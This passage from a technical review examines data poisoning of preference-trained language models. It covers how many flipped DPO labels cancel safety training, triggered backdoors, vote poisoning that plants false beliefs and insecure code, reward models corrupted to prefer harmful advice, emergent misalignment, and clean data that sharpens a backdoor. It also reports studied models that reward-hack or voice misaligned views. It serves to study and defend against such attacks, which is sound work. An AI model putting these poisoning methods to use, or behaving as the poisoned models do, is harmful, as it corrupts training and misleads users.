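$$g_{\text{honest}}=-\sigma(-z)\,\beta\,\Delta\psi,\qquad g_{\text{flipped}}=\sigma(z)\,\beta\,\Delta\psi$$

Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, the difference is

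$$g_{\text{flipped}}-g_{\text{honest}}=\beta\,\Delta\psi$$

The shift does not depend on the weights $\theta$, so a flip changes the gradient by the same vector throughout training. Only the mix of sources behind the shift changes with the margin. At a margin of 0, half of the shift comes from losing the honest pair's pull towards the safe answer and half from gaining a pull towards the harmful one. At a margin of 5, the honest pair would have pulled with only 0.7% of its full strength, so nearly all of the shift comes from the new pull towards the harmful answer.

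This gives a condition for cancelling safety training altogether. At the starting point every margin is zero, so with no labels flipped the total gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum\Delta\psi$, summed over all pairs. Each flip adds $\beta\,\Delta\psi$ for its own pair. The total is zero, and the model stays where it began, when the flipped pairs account for half of the summed feature difference. Either a random half of the pairs or a smaller set with larger differences can meet this condition. If a quarter of the pairs accounted for half of the total, flipping that quarter would be as effective as flipping a random half, which is the ratio Pathmanathan and colleagues found.

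Labelling noise could also explain why selection helps. Anthropic's researchers agreed with 63% of the crowdworkers' labels. If that share of the labels is correct, 100 random flips would make 63 correct labels wrong and 37 wrong labels correct, a net gain of 26 wrong labels for the attacker. Pairs with a large margin in a clean model are much less likely to be mislabelled, so most flips of those pairs would make a correct label wrong. The ratio of 100 to 26 is close to the fourfold saving in the experiments, but this rough estimate ignores how much the pairs differ in strength.

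### Why honest pairs oppose one attack more than the other

The theorem applies in the same way to flips with and without a trigger, so the difference between them must come from the other preference pairs. The explanation below is an interpretation, since none of these experiments tested it directly.

In the log-linear model, a small training step on an honest pair $j$ also changes the margin of every other pair $i$. If the step size is $\eta$, the change in $z_i$ is

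$$\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-z_j)\;\Delta\psi_i\cdot\Delta\psi_j$$

where $\Delta\psi_i$ again points from the harmful answer to the safe one. The dot product measures how far the two pairs differ in the same respects. Suppose pair $i$ is an untriggered request for help with a burglary and its label is flipped. The dataset also holds many honest pairs about burglary, theft and fraud, with similar differences between the safe and the harmful answer. Their dot products with pair $i$ are positive, so training on them restores the safe preference. The factor $\sigma(-z_j)$ makes this resistance grow as the model gets worse.

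A triggered pair also has features that exist only when the trigger is present, like the product $t\,h$ in the simplified reward model. Honest pairs still counteract the flipped label along the shared features, but their dot product with the flipped pair is zero along the trigger's own features, so nothing restores the safe preference there. The gradients from honest pairs also shrink as training makes untriggered behaviour safe. When the margin is 5, the combined gradient weight of 950 honest pairs is about the same as that of six flipped pairs that the model still ranks the honest way by the same margin.

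Under this explanation, the success of an untriggered attack depends on the ratio of false to honest labels on similar requests, so the attacker needs a large share of the data. The success of a triggered attack should depend more on the number of flipped pairs and the amount of training on them than on their share of the data.

After five epochs, 212 randomly chosen triggered flips had practically no effect, although they should have had some if almost nothing opposes a triggered flip. Noise in the labels may have weakened them, and five passes through 212 examples may have been too little training. A real network's features also change as it learns, and it may barely distinguish triggered prompts from untriggered ones until it has seen enough examples.

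### How many flips the proofs require

Yang and colleagues also derive limits on what an attacker can achieve. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the unpoisoned loss at the weights the attacker wants the model to end up with. It measures how hard the honest data would pull the model away from that target. The flips must cancel this pull, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If no feature vector is longer than 1, no single flip can shift the gradient by more than $2\beta$, so the number of flips must be at least

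$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

This is a minimum and can be far below the real requirement. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 identical honest pairs with a feature difference of length 1, and an attacker wants the model to stay at its starting point. The honest pairs' combined gradient has magnitude $500\beta$ there. The formula gives at least 250 flips, but each flip shifts the gradient by only $\beta$, so the attacker needs 500.

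A second limit takes account of direction. Let $B$ be the length of the largest shift that any one flip can cause, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between the shifts of any two pairs. This is 0 if all the shifts are at right angles and 1 if at least two of them lie along the same line. No attack with $K$ flips can succeed if

$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon>B\sqrt{K+\mu K(K-1)}$$

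With $\mu=0$, 100 flips can move the gradient by at most $10B$, and with $\mu=1$ by at most $100B$. Shifts from flips on unrelated subjects add up slowly, while shifts in the same direction can add up in full. A trigger in every flipped pair gives the shifts a shared component, which may be another reason why triggers help attacks. The condition can only rule attacks out, so an attack that meets it may still be impossible.

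Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker, and Pathmanathan and colleagues find that it makes the model easier to poison. These findings are compatible because $\beta$ scales the effect of honest pairs in the same way, so lowering it doesn't change the balance between honest and flipped pairs. Since the margin is $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot\Delta\psi$, reaching a given margin with a $\beta$ ten times smaller takes a change in the weights ten times larger. The model then moves further from its starting point in whatever direction the labels train it, including on triggered prompts.

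These results apply when the policy is log-linear and the attacker knows the features. For other models, a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount changes during training. The experiments were also small. In one, Yang and colleagues used 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and recovered a planted set of seven flips that moved a log-linear model close to the chosen target.

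Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds new answer pairs, with any feature difference, without changing existing ones. For DPO with a log-linear policy, they prove that a certain number of added pairs is enough to produce the attacker's target policy. This number grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset, and also with the distance between the target policy and the one clean training would produce.

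Yang and colleagues describe this as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the clean data, which goes further than the proof. Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO has the form

$$C\,\big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\big)^2-n$$

where $\theta^\dagger$ is the target, $\varepsilon'$ a tolerance, $C$ a constant that depends on the strength of an extra penalty on large changes, and $n$ the number of clean pairs. (This leaves out a rounding step.) It shrinks as $n$ grows, and once it falls below zero it rules nothing out. A triggered attack that needs only a fixed number of pairs is therefore compatible with these results.

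Nika and colleagues also find that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the starting model, because DPO tends to stay closer to that model. If PPO's need to discover harmful answers protects it, one would expect the opposite. But their analysis assumes that RLHF finds the exact best policy for its learned reward, which removes the discovery problem.

### A preference that rarely shows in the output

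A model trained with DPO may learn the poisoned preference without acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues found a large gap between what models learned and what they did. The paper mainly studies poisoned training data that also raises benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use it. In a side experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B for one epoch of DPO on HH data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned.

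The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer expressed an unsolicited negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without that view. Wu and colleagues then subtracted the log-probability of the rejected answer from that of the chosen answer.

| | Pythia-2.8B, before | Pythia-2.8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
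|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs where the negative answer is more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| Answers to new AI prompts that express a negative view | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that this may happen because DPO compares two answers and doesn't directly maximise the probability of either. Suppose a model answers a prompt with the negative answer 0.001% of the time and the neutral answer 0.1% of the time. Training then raises the probability of the negative answer to 0.002% and lowers that of the neutral answer to 0.0001%. The negative answer was 100 times less probable than the neutral one and is now 20 times more probable, so the model has learned the preference, but it still writes the negative answer only once in 50,000 attempts. The same reversal could occur if both probabilities fell, as long as the neutral answer's fell much further.

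The behaviour appears only if training makes negative answers in general more probable, including wordings that were not in the data. SFT raises the probability of the target answer itself. In Wu and colleagues' SFT experiments, at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%, 82% to 100% of answers to new triggered prompts showed the planted behaviour. Those experiments used other tasks, two of which required only a sentiment label or a multiple-choice answer, so they don't isolate the effect of the training method.

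Another possible explanation is that the models memorised which of two familiar texts to favour without learning a general rule about AI. Wu and colleagues measured the preference on the training pairs and the behaviour on new prompts. Measuring the preference on pairs kept out of training would help to distinguish the two explanations. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Pathmanathan and colleagues' models, by contrast, did write harmful answers when triggered. The team trained them for two to five epochs and targeted a different behaviour. Language models readily comply with many harmful requests until safety training discourages it, so a backdoor can bring back earlier behaviour. Before DPO, both of Wu and colleagues' models volunteered negative views of AI in only 1% of answers, so there was much less existing behaviour to strengthen.

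### Other losses, and votes without pairs

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO and the related methods identity preference optimisation (IPO), Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), and questioned the robustness of all four.

In a log-linear model, flipping a label shifts the IPO gradient by a fixed vector, as it does in DPO. IPO penalises the squared distance between a pair's margin $z$ and a target $c$. The slope of this loss is $2(z-c)$ for an unflipped label and $2(z+c)$ for a flipped one, so the difference is $4c$ whatever the margin.

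KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, rather than from pairs, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied what a user could change using only prompts and votes. Their simulated attacker wrote prompts that led the model to give either a true or a false answer, and voted for the false one. In the main experiments, they trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

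One target was a false belief that an invented animal exists. In multiple-choice tests, the model picked the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% after, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question itself. But when asked to write freely about the animal, the model went back to its original answer. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in only 16% of free answers.

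The attack was limited by how poorly the model's learning from the attacker's contrived prompts carried over to ordinary ones, not by KTO itself. When Hillel and colleagues skipped the votes and placed false answers directly after ordinary questions in the training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and wrote it in 93% of free answers.

Votes had more effect on computer code. The attacker favoured programs that skip a standard security check when connecting to a website, and the trained model left out the check in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to replace what it has learned. That would also fit the difference between Pathmanathan and colleagues' results on harmful compliance and Wu and colleagues' results on views about AI.

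In a further test with false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues hypothesise that clean feedback is "largely orthogonal" to the poison and so can't cancel it. This is the same idea as the zero dot product for triggered pairs, with the subject in place of the trigger. A subject that ordinary users rarely vote on could be open to this attack even in a very large dataset.

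Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, and the false statement appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form ones. They call this comparable to the KTO result, but 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to KTO's 51%. They didn't test whether votes can weaken refusals.

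## Bad advice preferred in one subject: how far a reward model carries it

The attacks described so far mixed flipped labels with correct ones, but Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, labelled the harmful answer as better in every pair. They trained two finished reward models further on 1,000 such pairs from a single subject, without a trigger. The reward models came to prefer harmful advice in seven other subjects too, but the preference was weaker on questions that were less like requests for advice.

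### The models and the pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained both reward models on 26 million curated preference pairs, as part of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* family. One builds on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the other on Qwen3-8B. Developers often download open reward models like these and use them unchanged, so an attacker could reach them by publishing a tampered copy.

The training pairs came from either medicine or personal finance. Each pair had an everyday question and two fluent answers, one sound and one harmful. In one financial pair, the answers differed over whether someone with credit card debt should give up an employer's pension contribution to pay off the debt faster.

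Puri and Prakash tried to make harm the only consistent difference between the two answers in each pair. The answers were similar in length and in how much they hedged. Half of the harmful answers recommended something dangerous, and half talked the user out of something necessary. The questions stated no belief or plan, so the reward model couldn't just learn to favour agreement with the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs, so the reward model couldn't succeed by recognising one writer's style.

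The control was a third version of each reward model, trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was labelled as preferred.

### How far the preference spread

The original Llama-based model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 test pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which each retrained version scored the harmful answer higher.

| Subject of the test pairs | Politeness control | Trained on medicine | Trained on finance |
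|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 22% | 99% | 97% |
| Finance | 3% | 83% | 100% |
| Home safety | 11% | 100% | 100% |
| Law | 13% | 97% | 100% |
| Sports | 10% | 95% | 98% |
| Careers | 9% | 86% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 6% | 86% | 98% |
| Relationships | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| All eight | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

Elsewhere the paper gives the finance version's average over all eight subjects as 95.5%. That appears to be an error, because the results listed beside it for each subject are unchanged and average 97.6%. Excluding the subject each version was trained on, the averages are 86.0% for medicine and 97.3% for finance. The Qwen-based model gave similar results, with 91.5% after medical training, 95.7% after financial training and 7.3% for the control. Almost all of these figures come from single training runs.

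The politeness pairs may explain the control's 9.5%. The politer answers in those pairs were longer, more hedged and less specific, and the harmful answers in the test set were also more hedged than the sound ones.

The margin, meaning the sound answer's score minus the harmful answer's, shows how strong each preference was, which the percentages don't. It averaged 37.1 in the original Llama-based model, 3.0 in the control, −2.6 after medical training and −3.6 after financial training. Politeness training alone had removed most of the margin, so the control is the better baseline for the effect of the false labels. Compared with the control, medical training lowered the margin by 7.4 in medicine and by an average of 5.4 in the other subjects. Financial training lowered it by 9.0 in finance and 6.2 elsewhere. In both cases, the drop in subjects that were not in the training data was about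 70% as large as the drop in the trained subject.

Much less of this preference carried over to open-ended questions. Puri and Prakash wrote 800 more pairs for eight questions that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) put to language models in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. The Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of these pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. The rates varied widely by question. They were 69% and 90% on one about a husband, but 1% and 18% on one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. The reward models seem to have learned to favour plausible bad advice on almost any subject, which is broader than the training data but narrower than a preference for harm in general.

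### Why the standard benchmark missed it

RewardBench 2 is a widely used test of whether reward models score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. The Llama-based Skywork model ranked first when Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *RewardBench 2*.

| RewardBench 2 score, Llama-based model | Original | Trained on medicine | Trained on finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.8 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
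| Safety | 96.3 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| Following precise instructions | 65.3 | 53.4 | 55.6 |

Both corrupted versions still beat the unmodified Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9. The finance version scored 79.0, which would have placed it sixth in Malik and colleagues' ranking. A developer who knew the model's score before corruption could notice the drop, but might attribute it to ordinary degradation from further training, especially since instruction-following fell most.

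The safety questions test whether a reward model correctly favours complying with a request or refusing it, not whether it prefers good advice to bad advice given in the same calm tone. The overall score also depends almost entirely on which answer the model ranks first, so it barely reflects how much closer the answers' scores have become.

This corruption would be much easier to find than a backdoor, because it appears without a secret word. Testing the reward model on a few dozen pairs of good and bad advice, on almost any everyday subject, would have exposed it.

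### Language models trained on the same pairs

Puri and Prakash also trained the two underlying language models on the same pairs, using only the harmful answers for SFT and both answers in each pair for DPO. For the language models, the table gives the share of test pairs in which the harmful answer was more probable, after adjusting for length.

| Preference for the harmful answer | Llama, medicine | Llama, finance | Qwen, medicine | Qwen, finance |
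|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8% | 24.8% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| After SFT | 54.2% | 56.1% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| After DPO | 66.8% | 71.2% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| Reward model | 87.6% | 97.6% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The gap is large, but the comparison isn't quite like for like. DPO trains $s(x,y)$, the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, while the table ranks answers by their current probability. Training could have made the harmful answer much more probable relative to the sound one and still left the sound one ahead, because the sound one was far more probable at the start. Comparing $s(x,y)$ for the two answers would show how much of the gap is real.

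The language models' written answers changed even less. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 1.2% to 8% of answers were misaligned after SFT. None of the 800 answers given after DPO were misaligned, although DPO had moved the Llama model's preferences further than SFT had. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap between preference and output when they used DPO to plant negative views of AI.

### How the scores reversed

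A reward model computes its score from the activation at the last token of the answer, a long list of numbers $h$ that represents what the network has read. The final layer multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $w$:

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between $w$ and $h$. In the Llama-based model, the product of their lengths is about 144 for both sound and harmful answers, so differences in score come from the angle. The score is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above 90°.

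| Average angle to $w$, Llama-based model | Sound answers | Harmful answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 |
| Trained on medicine | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 |
| Trained on finance | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 |

Puri and Prakash describe two stages. In the first, training moves sound and bad answers closer together. This also happened in the control, so it doesn't depend on harmful data. After 10 of the 63 training steps, about 70% of the original separation had gone, but the model still preferred the sound answer in 92% of pairs in the medical run and 97% in the financial run. In the second stage, which occurred only with harmful data, the preference reversed. A very small turn was enough, because near 90° one degree changes the score by about 2.5 points.

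Training turned the final layer's weights $w$ by less than half a degree, but it changed how the network represented the answers at the last token, which that layer takes as input. At that token, the angle between the activations for sound and harmful answers fell from 28° to about 4°. The network still kept some of the distinction, since the angle fell only from 29° to about 22° when the activations were averaged over all the tokens in an answer.

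The squeeze may be partly due to one training setting. Puri and Prakash used reward centring, which usually adds a penalty proportional to the square of the sum of a pair's two scores. Before training, sound answers in the test set scored about 30. With their coefficient of 0.01, two such answers in a politeness pair would incur a penalty of $0.01\times 60^2=36$, far more than the loss from ranking the pair wrongly. The easiest way to reduce this penalty is to pull the scores of sound answers towards zero, and they did end up close to zero in the control. This explanation is inferred from the published settings, and a run without the penalty would test it.

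It is also unclear whether the squeeze is needed for the reversal. DPO made the Llama language model favour most of the harmful answers even though it widened the angle between the two kinds of answer from 19° to more than 50°. Puri and Prakash suggest testing this by training a reward model under a rule that preserves its original margins and checking whether its preferences still reverse.

### The same spread in language models

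Researchers had already found a similar spread in language models, called emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in one narrow area leads to broad bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. On eight selected questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as violent advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

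The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. The GPT-4o models trained on insecure code usually kept refusing openly harmful requests. Models trained to accept such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Puri and Prakash's reward models kept most of their accuracy on questions about refusal. A poisoner could therefore make a model's advice worse without changing its results on refusal tests much.

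Reinforcement learning can also produce emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on tasks in health, law, car maintenance and code, using prompted language models as graders to reward inaccurate answers. The trained models were given no bad answers to imitate and received only a score for each answer they wrote. Training in many of these areas made the models misaligned on unrelated questions, and the effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

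*Reinforcement learning amplifies emergent misalignment from harmless rewards* (Jørgenvåg, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in open models. According to Puri and Prakash's summary, training with GRPO and a language model as grader caused more misalignment than SFT on the same number of samples, but only after a short warm-up. Without the warm-up, the models had trouble getting started, much as PPO did in the 2023 trigger-word experiment.

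Emergent misalignment doesn't occur in every model. Of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code, only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. The Skywork reward models have about 8 billion parameters. That contrast may be due more to the data than to the kind of model, since Wang and colleagues found that wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did.

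### Why the general rule may be easier to learn

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) asks why a model trained on bad medical advice also gives bad financial advice, which the training doesn't require. Puri and Prakash report that Soligo and colleagues showed a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone if training also penalises changes elsewhere. But for the same size of change to the parameters, the general solution fits the training data better and is more robust to random disturbance. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Soligo and colleagues also argue that the general solution has more influence on the kind of text used in pretraining.

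The simplified reward model from the trigger-word experiment illustrates the point about size. Let the score be $r=a\,h+b\,t\,h$, where $h$ is now the soundness of an answer and $t$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others. If every training pair is medical, the data constrain only the sum $a+b$. Suppose that sum must fall by 2. Lowering $b$ alone is a change of size 2 and affects only medicine. Lowering both $a$ and $b$ by 1 is a smaller change, of size $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.4$, but it also lowers the margin in every other subject. Training that favours small changes will therefore lower both.

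Honest pairs about other subjects would push $a$ back up, so their absence is the most important limit on Puri and Prakash's result. Their experiment resembles tampering with a finished reward model. It provides much weaker evidence about a dishonest annotator, whose 1,000 false labels would make up 0.004% of the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork models. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned conversations about murder among honest pairs on everything else, their chatbot's backdoor was mostly confined to that topic.

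Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in SFT datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and at 75% for code. The correct examples came from the same subject as the incorrect ones, so these figures don't show how well correct examples from other subjects would limit the misalignment.

Others have tried to contain the misalignment without changing the data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice. None produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and was clearly less misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein had more success by stopping training early, which let them avoid misalignment in five of seven cases while keeping at least 90% of the skill being taught. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is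 a reliable fix, because in their runs the skill and the misalignment kept growing together.

### What spreads, and how far

Wang and colleagues propose that the model takes on a character. During pretraining it learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes the advice more probable, and the character's other habits come with it. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activations into separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the retrained models.

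Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, located a similar structure in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful training. Blocking it during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size made no difference. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so this doesn't show that broad misalignment can be separated from that behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers better evidence that it can. Removing a small set of parameters before training reduced broad misalignment, even when the researchers had identified those parameters from a different subject. The results suggest that these parameters are largely separate from those behind the narrow behaviour.

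Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a change of character. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the retrained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Prompts that told a model to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average.

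Puri and Prakash's results fit this second account well. The reversal was nearly complete for advice, partial for open-ended questions that resembled requests for advice, and almost absent for questions about opinions. A full change of character would have affected all three more evenly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports the same gradient in language models. A model trained on wrong career advice was generally most misaligned on questions about safety and harm, which were the closest to its training data.

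The two accounts may be compatible. Distance can explain how far a preference spreads without explaining why the model learned "harmful" rather than some other feature of the answers. An existing representation of bad characters could explain why it learned that feature. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) consider the question open in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

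### From a corrupted scorer to a chatbot

Nobody trained a chatbot against the corrupted reward models, so the harm to users is still an inference. Wang and colleagues' experiments with o3-mini make such harm plausible, but their graders followed written instructions and were not trained on preference pairs.

The squeezed scores could slow such an attack. Razin and colleagues link the speed of training to the variance of the scores, which gives a rough idea of how much. The gap in scores between sound and harmful answers shrank by a factor of 14 after medical training, from 37.1 to 2.6. For a chatbot that gives harmful advice equally often in both cases, the variance would be about 200 times smaller. But a developer who rescales the scores before training would remove much of this protection.

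On the other hand, PPO might discover bad advice more easily than compliance with dangerous requests. Even before the harmful training, both language models assigned the harmful answer a higher probability than the other answer in about a quarter of the test pairs.

Later training on honest data might also undo the damage. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned by learning to write insecure code. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5% after the same number of steps.

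## How clean examples can tie bad behaviour to a trigger

Adding clean examples to a poisoned dataset can make the poisoned ones more effective. If the poisoned examples share a trigger, similar clean examples without it can teach the model to behave badly only when the trigger is present. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which poisoned examples had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones. They trained their language models by supervised fine-tuning, without preference labels, so it is still unclear whether the effect occurs in preference data.

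### A backdoor that appears only after dilution

The main experiment used a harmless trait, answering in German. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write only in German, then gave it prompts in which a user called Michael asked it to continue a list of numbers. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. For the clean examples, the same model, without the German instruction, continued lists for users with other names or no name. The researchers then trained fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked them everyday questions.

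A model can pick up a trait from such lists if it starts from the same parameters as the model that wrote them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. But copies trained on only 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists, the copies answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the same 5,000 lists for as many steps as the mixture still had no effect. More poison doesn't explain it either, since 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4% of answers. The effect did require the trigger, because removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers in each of nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

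A second test came closer to safety training. Its poisoned examples showed reward hacking, satisfying a grading rule without properly doing the task. Each had a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, paired with a normal assistant prompt.

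Clarke and colleagues then asked unrelated questions to test whether the model had become more broadly misaligned. After training on poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of its answers under the grading prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7% under the grading prompt but was 4.5% under the normal prompt, about the same as before training. A developer who tested the poisoned examples by training on them alone would have seen little wrong with them.

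This effect is much smaller than the one with German. The figures are also slightly inflated because they come from the worst of five checkpoints in each run. Measured the same way, models trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% under the grading prompt, still far below 15.7%. All the training sets had 970 examples, so extra training doesn't explain the difference.

The effect also occurred in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. With 500 poisoned images, the network mistook 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. When they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, that share rose to 60.5%, but the network mistook almost no unpatched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7.

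Trained on the poisoned images alone, the network read almost every patched 0 to 4 as a 7, but it also misread 83.5% of the unpatched ones. Adding clean images corrected the errors on unpatched digits but not those on patched ones. The clean images therefore confined the bad behaviour to images with the trigger, among the kind that had been poisoned, but also spread the trigger's effect to other kinds of image.

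### Which clean examples matter

The clean examples had the strongest effect when they closely resembled the poisoned ones. In the reward-hacking test, Clarke and colleagues kept the same poisoned examples, which made up 20% of the data, and replaced the clean ones with public datasets.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the grading prompt |
|---|---|
| Answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 9.7% |
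| Coding instructions (CodeAlpaca) | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions (Open-Platypus) | 7.6% |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 6.0% |
| None (poisoned examples only) | 6.7% |

In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate from 33.6% to zero. Replacing half of them reduced it to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. Unrelated data can therefore weaken the backdoor without removing it, as long as some closely matched clean examples remain.

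Another experiment varied how closely the clean examples matched the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples named birds by obsolete names from a 19th-century book, and the trait was to answer other questions like someone from that century. Clean examples with the modern names of the same birds raised the rate of such answers in Qwen3-8B to 60%, while names of other birds raised it to about 40%. General instructions had no effect. These percentages are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers that it had counted as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed the trait coherently.

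### A regression model of the effect

In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could predict the trait. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model links the trait mostly to the task, which is the stronger signal. On their account, clean examples shift that link to the trigger because they contain the task without the trait, which makes the trigger the better predictor.

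They express this as a ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Let $\theta$ be the amount of the trait in the poisoned examples, and let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the amounts that the model attributes to the task and to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, training minimises

$$n_p\,(\theta-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2+a\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

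The first term is the error on the $n_p$ poisoned examples. The second is the error on the $n_c$ clean examples, where any trait the model attributes to the task is a mistake. The number $q$ measures how well the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The last two terms penalise changes to the original model. The constant $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because a whole task is a stronger signal than a single name and the model can use it with a smaller change.

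Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}}=c\,b_{\text{trig}}$$

Each clean example makes it more costly to attribute the trait to the task, which shifts it towards the trigger. The share attributed to the trigger is

$$L=\frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta}=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Clarke and colleagues chose $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean ones ($q=1$), the results are:

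| Clean examples | Calculation of $L$ | Share attributed to the trigger | Share attributed to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.297) | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) | 0.76 | 0.01 |

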